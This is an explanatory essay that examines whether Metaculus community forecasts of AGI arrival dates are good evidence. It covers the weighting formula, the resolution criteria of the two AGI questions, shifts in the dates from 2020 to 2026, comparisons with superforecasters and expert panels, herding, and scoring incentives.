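# Are Metaculus forecasts of AGI good evidence about when it will arrive?

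## What does Metaculus ask about AGI, and where do its dates come from?

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events, such as election results and disease outbreaks. Two of its questions are about the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can handle most of the mental work people do. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, an essay on its methods, Metaculus calls its AGI question one of its most cited. The dates that journalists and researchers quote summarize probabilities that volunteers enter on the site. The formula that produces these dates gives most of the weight to the most recent forecasts.

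### How the site works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, which is now a public benefit corporation. Anyone can sign up to forecast and to propose questions, which moderators edit and approve or reject. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for when it is settled and with what answer, and only the site's administrators can settle it. Metaculus distinguishes itself from prediction markets, where participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, and from opinion polls, which have no right answer to score people against. Its forecasters stake no money. They state probabilities, which the site scores once the outcome is known.

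Forecasters answer a Metaculus question that begins with "when" by drawing a probability curve over a timeline rather than entering a single date. They start with a bell-shaped curve, which they can slide, widen or narrow, and they can combine up to five such curves and choose how much each counts. Someone who thinks that AGI will come either by 2030 or not until late in the century can put 60% on an early curve and 40% on a late one. The site then marks the dates by which the forecaster gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the event will have happened. The 50% date is the median. The forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive after it as before it, and may consider a different date the most likely.

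The figure that outsiders quote is the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts in which recent forecasts count for more. The site keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. Forecast number *n* then gets a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. Suppose that five people have answered, and treat each answer as a single date for simplicity:

| Forecaster | Order of forecast | Date | Share of the weight |
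|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 (oldest) | 2050 | 9% |
| Ben | 2 | 2040 | 14% |
| Chloe | 3 | 2035 | 19% |
| Dev | 4 | 2031 | 25% |
| Eva | 5 (newest) | 2029 | 32% |

The ordinary median would be Chloe's 2035, since two forecasts are earlier and two are later. The weighted median is the date at which the weights, added up from the earliest forecast, pass half the total. Eva's forecast has 32% of the weight, and Dev's brings the total to 57%, so the weighted median is Dev's date, 2031. Suppose Ana then returns to the site and confirms her old forecast of 2050. Her forecast becomes the newest, everyone else's moves down a place, and the weighted median rises to 2035 even though nobody has changed their mind.

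With real forecasts, the site averages the five curves using the same weights and reports the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%. The range printed beside the median, from the 25% date to the 75% date, therefore reflects both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

The weighting limits the influence of old forecasts, which matters for a question that has been open since 2020. It also makes the number of forecasters on the page a poor guide to how many people have much influence on the date. If 1,900 forecasts are standing, the formula gives about half the total weight to the newest 60.

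Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. After that, forecasters can see it before they answer, unless they choose to hide it. The Community Prediction excludes bots by default.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus said it weighted forecasters by past performance and then "extremised" the result, which means moving it further from 50%, for instance from 70% to 80%. It did only slightly better than the Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score (the average squared error of yes/no forecasts, where 0 is perfect) of 0.107 against 0.108. The AGI dates in circulation are Community Predictions, which don't weight forecasters by past performance.

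### The two AGI questions

A Metaculus user named Anthony wrote the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020 and has drawn about 1,800 forecasters. This question (the "weak AGI question" from here on) concerns the public announcement of a single system that can pass a short list of tests.

The "general AI question", Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020 and has about 1,900 forecasters. Its tests are harder than the other question's and include robotics. News reports and blog posts often cite either question as the Metaculus AGI forecast, although their medians have differed by three to fifteen years.

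Both questions accept dates up to about the year 2200, and forecasters can assign some probability to later dates. In August 2025 the combined forecast on the weak AGI question gave a 2.3% chance to dates after 2200 and 0.1% to dates before March 2020, more than five years in the past. The 0.1% presumably comes from smooth curves with long tails, or from very old forecasts that nobody has updated.

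### How the dates have moved

For the early years, the readings are found mostly in other people's writing. The technology news site The Decoder recorded several in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published in early 2023. The research group Epoch AI took a reading in October 2022 for a review of AGI forecasts, and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours took one in December 2024 for *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, kept a copy from February 2026.

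| Date of reading | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
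| Between February 2025 and February 2026 | 19 November 2027 | August 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast for general AI moved about 25 years earlier in roughly twelve months during 2022 and early 2023. The Decoder attributed this to advances in language models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 can explain only part of the change, because the forecast had already moved by about 18 years in October.

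Since then the dates have moved in both directions. The general AI median was April 2030 in February 2025 and reached August 2033 at some point in the following year. By December 2026 it was back within eleven days of its February 2025 value. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes a similar swing in other AGI forecasts, which shortened sharply after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, then lengthened again as the limits of such models became apparent.

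The weak AGI question was still open at its latest available reading, taken between July and October 2026. The middle half of its forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. In early 2023 the median forecast was January 2026, and that date passed without a resolution. This does not quite prove that no system had met the criteria by then, because Metaculus dates the resolution of such questions to when the criteria were met, and administrators may recognise this only later.

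### How people use the dates

The Decoder's article is a fair example of how the press uses these forecasts. The Decoder reported in its headline that Metaculus predicts human-like AI "by 2026". That date was the median forecast, January 2026, on the weak AGI question, so forecasters gave about even odds that AI would still not have passed even this easier set of tests by then. The article explains both questions and gives the later date for the harder one, but the headline includes only the earlier date and omits the uncertainty.

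80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, treats the forecasters as one of five groups of experts. It compares the dates by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance:

- leaders of AI companies: 2026
- Metaculus forecasters: 2027
- Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records: about 2029
- published AI researchers: about 2032
- 33 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), who answered in 2022: the late 2040s

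These figures date from 2022 to early 2025, and the groups did not all have the same definition in mind. 80,000 Hours criticizes all of the forecasts. It objects to Metaculus's definition of AGI and suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule it in or out.

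Epoch AI's review tried to quantify how much to trust each source. It separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgement. For the judgement-based forecasts, each staff member estimated how likely each forecaster or crowd was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Epoch AI then scaled the estimates to add up to 1 and averaged them across the team.

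| Judgement-based forecast | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecasting researcher | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 2059 | 0.08 |

Metaculus's weight of 0.23 was slightly above the 0.20 that an even split among the five sources would have given it. The weight is Metaculus's share of trust within this group, not the probability that its forecast was right, and Epoch AI warned against taking the weights too literally. Epoch AI called the site's general record strong but its accuracy on long-range AI questions unclear. The sources also overlap, since Samotsvety chose its members partly for their performance on Metaculus. The weights date from 2022, when the general AI question had 314 forecasters and a 90% date of 2193, so they are weak evidence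 of how Epoch AI would rate the site today.

### Three things a median might be evidence of

People who quote a Metaculus date may be making a claim about when AGI will arrive, what interested people believe, or how that belief is changing. The date is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that a Metaculus median is good evidence about when AGI will arrive is the hardest to support. The question has to describe the event the reader cares about, and the forecasters need some real insight into that event and a reason to take care over a question that may stay open for decades. The median alone doesn't show whether these conditions are met. It is also hard to check against events. If the 50% date passes and the event hasn't happened, that counts only mildly against the forecast, because the forecasters gave that outcome even odds.

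The median is much better evidence of what Metaculus forecasters believe about AGI than of when it will arrive. These forecasters chose to join the site and to answer a question about AGI, and the median mostly reflects those who updated their forecasts recently. They don't represent the public or AI researchers. Still, the Metaculus forecasts clearly show that expecting AGI within a few years is not an eccentric view among people who follow the subject closely.

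Changes in the median forecast can be informative even when the median itself is not. If a question's criteria are too easy, they were too easy last year as well, so a large shift still suggests that forecasters' views of the field have changed. But the median can also shift because different people are forecasting. The weak AGI question went from about 20 forecasters in early 2020 to 747 in early 2023, so part of the fall in its median over those years may reflect the views of new forecasters rather than new information.

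The passing of time complicates the comparison further. In February 2025, forecasters on the general AI question put a 25% probability on dates before 10 October 2026, and the question was still open after that day. Someone who held the February 2025 forecast and had since learned only that AGI had not arrived would remove that 25% and rescale the rest. Their new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached a cumulative probability of 62.5% (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%), which was somewhere between April 2030 and April 2038. The actual median on 6 December 2026 was 15 April 2030, at the very start of that range. So although the median had barely moved in 22 months, forecasters now expected AGI sooner than the February 2025 forecast implied, either because they had changed their minds or because different people were answering.

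## Do the questions measure the arrival of AGI?

Both of Metaculus's AGI questions depend on whether one system can pass four specific tests, not on whether AGI has arrived in the broad sense that most readers have in mind. By late 2026, AI seemed close to meeting the conditions of the weak AGI question, for which the main remaining test is a video game from 1984. The general AI question depends largely on whether a robot can put together a model car.

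### The tests for weak AGI

An early copy of the question, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four things the system must do, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award for holding a text conversation that judges can't tell from a person's
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret (in "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", the reader has to work out what "it" is)
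- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted on X that AI had met three of the four criteria. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game (Blockchain.News, *Metacalculus Bet Update*, 2026).

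Mollick's tally is looser than the question's criteria because it combines the results of three models, while the question requires one system to pass every test. Newer models are stronger than all three, so one of them may be able to do this, but it still has to be demonstrated. The early version of the question also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to check because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. Some later copies of the question omit this limit.

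The Turing test has a different problem. The Loebner Prize has lapsed, so Metaculus has to decide which other tests are similar enough. Metaculus administrators have noted that past Loebner judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests that fooling people in small talk would not count.

The Atari condition may still be unmet because nobody has a strong reason to attempt it. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist tried OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator on games because of this condition, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. AI has improved at games since then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games in September 2026. That doesn't prove it could finish *Montezuma's Revenge* within the time limit. However, the Metaculus question will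 stay open if no one runs the test, just as it will if AI fails it.

Forecasters seem to allow for such delays. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. Its median in November 2025 was 29 April 2026, while the weak AGI median a few weeks earlier was 17 October 2027. The Montezuma question may not require all 24 rooms, and only 62 people had answered it. Still, the 18-month gap suggests that forecasters on the weak AGI question expected more than the game to delay its resolution.

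Mollick returned to the subject in March 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he cited a post by Stefan Schubert and noted that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. This can be true only of the last months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since the median forecast was still October 2042 at the start of that year. But it is odd that the date moved later at all while AI was passing most of the tests.

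### The tests for general AI

The conditions of the general AI question are harder, and Metaculus requires only that at least some humans can meet them. In a copy of the question with an older version of the exam condition, the system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions
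- average at least 90% on the MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, with one attempt at each

Metaculus had not recognised any system as meeting all four tests by 6 December 2026. Longterm Wiki summarizes an earlier analysis that found AI closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and further behind in robotics and coding. Coding is no longer a weak point, so the robotics test is now the most obvious obstacle.

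The exact thresholds could also produce odd results. Because the exam condition applies to every subject, a faulty answer key in one of them could delay the question's resolution. The robot condition requires only one successful demonstration, so a robot that built the car once after many failures would pass, even though it would be too unreliable to use in a factory.

### Who decides, and could a company game the tests?

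Either question can resolve without a public test if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. This rule helps when no one runs a test, but it relies on companies that stand to gain from being first.

The word "credible" leaves room to reject a boast, and a vague announcement would not qualify anyway. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday* (Bauschard, 2026) observes that this was not a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and that Astra had passed. The statement was not about SAT papers or Atari games either.

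If people disagree about whether a system meets the weak AGI criteria, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The author chooses both experts. Metaculus requires him to do so in good faith, but much still depends on his judgement. The general AI question has a similar committee, which can also resolve the question by vote without a demonstration or a statement from the developers.

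A company could also train a system specifically to pass the tests. Both questions try to prevent this by requiring a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing a game. This is meant to exclude separate programs that are each built for one test and share a menu.

Critics in online forums reply that the clause doesn't achieve this. Someone could train an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One neural network would then do all these tasks and could talk about them, yet it might be no better at anything else. The 100-hour limit also doesn't clearly rule out long practice on very similar games beforehand.

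Defenders point out that the question's text calls for a system "applicable to many problems", and that no company appears to have built a model just to pass these tests. The second point is weaker than it looks, since it may only show that nobody wants the title of first weakly general AI. But the gaming objection is also weaker than it was, because the models that now come closest to passing are general-purpose ones trained for other reasons.

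### Are these the right tests?

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours considers the general AI definition both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because the question would stay open until a robot could assemble a model car, which might be years after AI could do remote office jobs or help with scientific research. It is too lax because none of the tests involves working towards a goal over a long period or having a new scientific insight. Todd thinks a model could easily pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

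These two faults push the date in opposite directions. If the robot test is the last one AI passes, the Metaculus date is later than the arrival of AI that can do most mental work. If long projects turn out to be harder, the date is too early. A reader can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a few years, because no one knows which ability will come last.

Forum critics make a broader version of the second complaint, arguing that answering exam questions, solving programming puzzles and working out what pronouns refer to are narrow tasks, and that success on them doesn't imply general ability. The usual answer is that a single system that could do such different things could probably do many others. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, when most AI programs did one thing. It is less convincing now that language models handle short questions on almost any subject but have had more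 trouble with long tasks.

*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a play-money betting market on Manifold, gives a 76% chance that the question's criteria are too weak. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Because traders have staked very little and the result depends on one person's feelings, the figure mostly shows that doubt about the criteria is common enough for people to bet on it.

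Leong noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) that the dates in both questions are for when such systems become publicly known, which may be later than when they exist. If a company kept a qualifying system secret for a year, the resolution would be delayed by a year.

A Metaculus question writer, who apparently wrote the general AI question, later called one earlier definition of AGI out of date and offered a stricter one. The new definition drops the robot and the written exams and relies entirely on a harder Turing test. The conversation lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human participants must be experts on AI and the ways it fails. The AI passes if at least half the judges think it seems more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. This removes benchmarks that go out of date, but it still doesn't test whether AI can finish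 a month's work.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

Even well-chosen criteria affect a forecast only if the forecaster reads them. Someone who reads only "general AI" in the question's title may enter a date for AGI as they imagine it.

One forum critic argued that anybody who had read the conditions would expect later dates than the medians of the time, 2027 for weak AGI and 2032 for general AI. A judge in a Turing test could ask how to make a chemical weapon, and any mainstream chatbot would reveal that it was a machine by refusing. Someone would therefore have to build or adapt a system to pass, and it's not obvious who would. The critic thought the limit on SAT exams in the training data was just as unlikely to be met.

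Another participant thought the dates were defensible based on the question's wording alone. The tasks are all short, so AI might well pass them within a few years and still be unable to replace most office workers. On this view, a forecaster can expect the question to resolve soon and AGI to arrive much later. Both participants doubted whether the medians reflect the criteria, and on either reading a journalist can't treat the date as a forecast of human-level AI.

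The direct evidence of how people approach the question is mixed. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against it specifically because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" clause, so at least some people read the resolution criteria. On Metaculus, users can list the factors they think will affect a forecast. The top five for weak AGI in October 2025 were a Chinese war over Taiwan, a joke about AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, the reliability of AI agents, long-term contracts for computing power, and limits on electricity and chip exports. None mentions any of the four tests. The list reflects only a few dozen votes, but it looks more like a discussion of AI progress in general than of those tests.

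Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement between forecasters, however. The superforecasters in the comparison by 80,000 Hours used the same definition as Metaculus, but the date by which they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving was about twenty years later. Different people made the two forecasts, one before ChatGPT came out and one after.

### Do the dates fit together?

If forecasters have a consistent picture of the future, their answers to related questions should agree. The 2021 Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* concerns the delay between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In a copy of Metaculus from between July and October 2026, the median delay was 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak AGI median of 3 September 2027 gives a date in early January 2030 for superintelligence. The median for general AI, whose criteria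 include passing an exam and building a model car, was 8 November 2030. Superintelligence would therefore arrive ten months before general AI.

People noticed this long ago. In the forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, which probably dates from around the end of 2022, a commenter said that others had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice without any effect. It was much larger then:

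| Reading | Weak AGI median | Median delay | Sum | General AI median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2022 | 2027 | about 10 months | about 2028 | 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 32.8 months | July 2030 | June 2033 |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | 28.1 months | January 2030 | November 2030 |

The sum is not a proper forecast, though, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. Suppose that weak AGI is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, and that superintelligence is equally likely to follow one, two or nine years after that. Each median is two years, so the medians sum to four. But the nine possible combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten.

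The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. The middle half of the weak AGI forecast starts 11 months before the median and ends 26 months after it. The middle half of the delay forecast runs from about 8 to 117 months. If the date of weak AGI and the delay are independent, a rough calculation from these figures gives about a 43% chance of superintelligence by 8 November 2030. The superintelligence median would then fall after the general AI median, and there would be no puzzle. The medians add up exactly only if an earlier weak AGI always means a shorter delay. Fast progress could plausibly bring both, so the right answer is probably somewhere between these two cases.

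Different people also answered the questions. The one on the delay had 357 forecasters, far fewer than the other two, and the site doesn't require anyone's answers to be consistent. Superintelligence could conceivably come first, too, since an AI could surpass people at intellectual work before anyone demonstrated the robot. The ten-month mismatch in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of confusion. The ten-year mismatch in the earlier thread is harder to explain in these ways, and it suggests that many forecasters at the time were not thinking about the questions together.

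### The case for an imperfect definition

The main defence of the criteria is that some definition is better than none. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose contributors come from about thirty institutions, argues that the lack of a concrete definition obscures the gap between today's AI and human-level cognition. If Metaculus had asked only when "AGI" would arrive, forecasters could never have agreed on whether it had, and the site could not have scored their forecasts. Building a model car is an odd test of intelligence, but people can usually tell whether a robot has done it.

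Some evidence supports the other defence, that changes in the median are informative even when the definition is poor. Todd admits the problems with the definition but thinks the fall in the Metaculus forecast reflects a wider pattern, because other groups shortened their estimates too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* shows that when the Metaculus forecast lengthened in 2025, several prominent people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also moved their dates later.

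This defence works only while the tests are still some way off and the wording stays the same. The weak AGI question no longer meets the first condition, because most of its tests are apparently within reach. Its median has moved a few months later since August 2025, during a period of rapid progress in AI. The date increasingly depends on when someone will have an AI play an old video game and publish the result. The general AI median is more informative about changes in opinion, because the robot test still requires a real advance.

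## Who makes the forecasts, and what reason have they to be careful?

The Metaculus AGI dates come from volunteers who chose the subject themselves. Other groups that answered similar questions gave dates up to two decades later, though this alone doesn't show Metaculus is wrong. Its forecasters can also see the current median as they answer, and the site's points give them very little reason to spend time on questions that close in 2199 or 2200.

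### Who chooses to forecast AGI

Critics argue that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to answer Metaculus's questions about it. Suppose that out of 100 well-informed people, 40 expect AGI before 2035 and 60 expect it later. If 30% of the early group answer but only 10% of the late group do, Metaculus receives 12 early forecasts and 6 late ones. The median forecast is before 2035, although most of the 100 people expect a later date. Having ten times as many forecasters would not correct this if the proportions stayed the same.

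The weighting toward recent forecasts may add to this effect. People who follow AI news closely probably update more often, and each update restores their forecast to full weight.

The suspicion is mainly about two overlapping communities: rationalists, who discuss reasoning and AI on websites such as LessWrong, and effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. Both have long taken the prospect of AGI seriously. Metaculus lists effective altruism and artificial intelligence among its six main focus areas, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. These links don't show how many of the 1,900 forecasters belong to either community, and Todd's suspicion that the forecasters are "unusually into AI" is also only an impression.

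A related complaint is that people cite Metaculus as expert opinion. When one article listed it among expert predictions of human-level AI, a forum critic objected that anyone can open an account and forecast. The article's writers agreed to change the wording but defended the site's track record. Both had a point, because a crowd of non-experts can forecast well, but its forecast is not evidence of what experts think.

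Selection also affects experts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compared public predictions of human-level AI and found that the median AGI researcher expected it about two decades sooner than the median among other AI researchers. AI Impacts suggests that people who are optimistic about AGI are more likely to make it their career, but acknowledges that AGI researchers might expect earlier dates because they know more. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000, and the comparison was not about Metaculus users.

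### What other groups forecast

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI or other risks to humanity. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives their dates for "advanced AI" alongside the Metaculus medians of 31 October 2022, when the participants stopped updating their forecasts.

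| Group | Number answering | Median date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |
| Metaculus, general AI | about 300 | 2040 | – |
| Metaculus, weak AGI | under 750 | 2028 | – |

The tournament's definition differed from Metaculus's, although 80,000 Hours describes them as the same. It included the long Turing test, the exam questions and the programming problems from Metaculus's general AI question, but replaced the model car task with *Montezuma's Revenge*. This made its criteria harder than those for weak AGI and easier than those for general AI. Metaculus forecasters would presumably have given a date between 2028 and 2040 for these criteria, so the superforecasters' date was 20 to 32 years later and the experts' was 6 to 18 years later.

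The tournament also had selection effects. One way for experts to join was through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which invited readers to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Some of the experts may therefore have come from the same community that critics suspect of skewing Metaculus. Fewer than 60 of the 169 participants gave a date for advanced AI, and the AI experts' median is based on nine people.

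The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Those who answered a survey after the tournament had given 2060 as their median date for advanced AI. In the survey, however, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely or would transform society as profoundly. They evidently thought a system could pass the four tests long before it could do everyone's job.

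A more recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

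These medians leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. With that chance included, the experts' forecast reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, the year the conditional forecast reaches 75%. On 6 December 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was 15 April 2030.

Metaculus and LEAP define AGI too differently for the gap of twenty years or more to be a disagreement about the same question. LEAP's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system could pass the Metaculus tests and still fall far short of LEAP's standard, although LEAP doesn't require it to control a robot.

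LEAP's members seem to put in some effort. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. But each survey covers several topics, and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says his own forecasts for it were rushed.

### What a gap between groups can show

When superforecasters and people who follow AI closely disagree about when AGI will arrive, at least one group is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. People who follow AI closely may expect AGI soon because their enthusiasm drew them to the subject, or because they noticed progress that others missed. Superforecasters are less likely to have chosen the subject out of enthusiasm, but most of them built their records on short-term political questions, where predicting little change is often right. That habit could lead them to predict too late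 a date for AGI.

AI Impacts gives a reason to think that most of the bias is among the enthusiasts. If a few optimists leave a large field for a small one, the small field becomes much more optimistic, while the average in the large one barely changes. This argument works only if the optimists left because of their temperament. If they knew something the others didn't, the small group could be more accurate.

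*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than superforecasters about long-term threats, particularly from AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had materially changed the other's mind.

The superforecasters' median was 14 years later than the experts' in the 2022 tournament, but three years earlier in the 2026 panel. Questions that have already been settled are better evidence of who is biased, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated recent progress most. The 2022 gap is therefore a reason to doubt the Metaculus date of 2040, but not to replace it with 2060.

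### What a visible median does to the forecasts

A forecaster who opens either AGI question sees the current median before entering a date. Someone who vaguely expects AGI to be decades away may see a median of 2030 and enter 2038. This pull toward a number one has just seen is called anchoring. Others move toward the median deliberately because they trust the crowd more than themselves. Both lead to herding, so the forecasts agree more closely than the forecasters' own information justifies.

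Deferring to the crowd is often sensible for an individual, but it makes the crowd less informative. For a simple average of *n* forecasts, if the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the crowd is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters and a correlation of just 0.1, the answer is 10. At 0.01 it is 95. The Metaculus median is weighted and so doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the lesson is the same: once errors are correlated, more forecasters add very little. They don't have to copy one another for this to happen, since reading the same blogs and reacting to the same product launches has a similar effect.

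Scoring rules can also reward copying. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for sites that compare each person's Brier score with the average score of everyone on the question. Suppose two people give an event 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about it, enters their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while the copier's is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their errors average 0.20 and the copier's is 0.16, so the copier beats their average by 0.04 in both cases.

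Metaculus uses a different formula, but copying works there too. Either Lawsen or Sempere (the paper doesn't specify which), then one of its top 50 forecasters, thought that someone who copied the median without thinking could reach the top 100 within a few months. Christian Williams of Metaculus later acknowledged in a forum that copying still earns a high score for accuracy across many questions, and said the company was monitoring the problem.

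Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes the median slow to respond to news, because people who copy to save effort rarely come back to update. But they don't think copying is always harmful, since it gets boring, and a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly may still improve the median.

One of Metaculus's two main defences is to hide the median when a question opens. The site normally takes one type of score when it reveals the median, and the weak AGI question's page dates that score two days after the question opened. This suggests that forecasters had only about two days without the median. Nearly all of the question's forecasters arrived later.

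Weighting by recency does more, at least to reduce the influence of old forecasts. Among 1,900 forecasts, one with 100 newer forecasts counts 31% as much as the newest, and one with 500 newer ones counts 0.2% as much. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in December 2026, so new forecasters alone would push a forecast back 100 places in about six months. Forecasters who return to update theirs speed this up. But if new and returning forecasters simply move toward the median, their recent forecasts aren't independent.

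In the 2022 tournament, participants could see one another's views. Over its course, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 38%. The AI experts' spread rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one or two could account for the rise. Discussion therefore doesn't always bring forecasts together, and the superforecasters may have converged by learning from one another rather than by herding. Some participants also knew about Metaculus and argued for later dates on the grounds that its AI forecasts were too optimistic.

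### What a careful forecast earns

Metaculus awards points for forecasts on these questions, not money. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads probability evenly over the possible dates, and its Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's. Both use a logarithm of the probability placed around the correct date. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the best possible Baseline score on a question about a date or quantity is 183.

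That score is an average over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. The general AI question runs for about 179 years, until December 2199, so even a perfect forecast earns only about one point per year.

Suppose a forecaster spends a weekend reading about AI and then, in January 2027, doubles the probability they give to what turns out to be the right date. On Metaculus's scale, doubling is worth about 35 points while the forecast stands. If the question resolves in January 2031, the update has stood for 4 years out of 179, so it adds about 0.8 points. By comparison, if a yes/no question closes next month and resolves yes, a forecaster who enters 80% for the whole month gets 20 more points than they would have with 70%.

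A forecaster who correctly expects AGI next century would earn more points than one who correctly expects it soon, but is very unlikely to live to receive them. A perfect forecast entered in January 2027 would earn about 4 points if the question resolved in January 2031, and about 76 if it resolved in January 2101, when someone born in 2000 would be about 101. If AGI arrives sooner, the forecaster who expected it next century can lose points during their lifetime.

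Medals may come even later. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question belongs to a fixed period based on its scheduled closing date, even if it closes early. Applied literally, this rule would put the general AI question in a competition that runs until at least the end of 2199.

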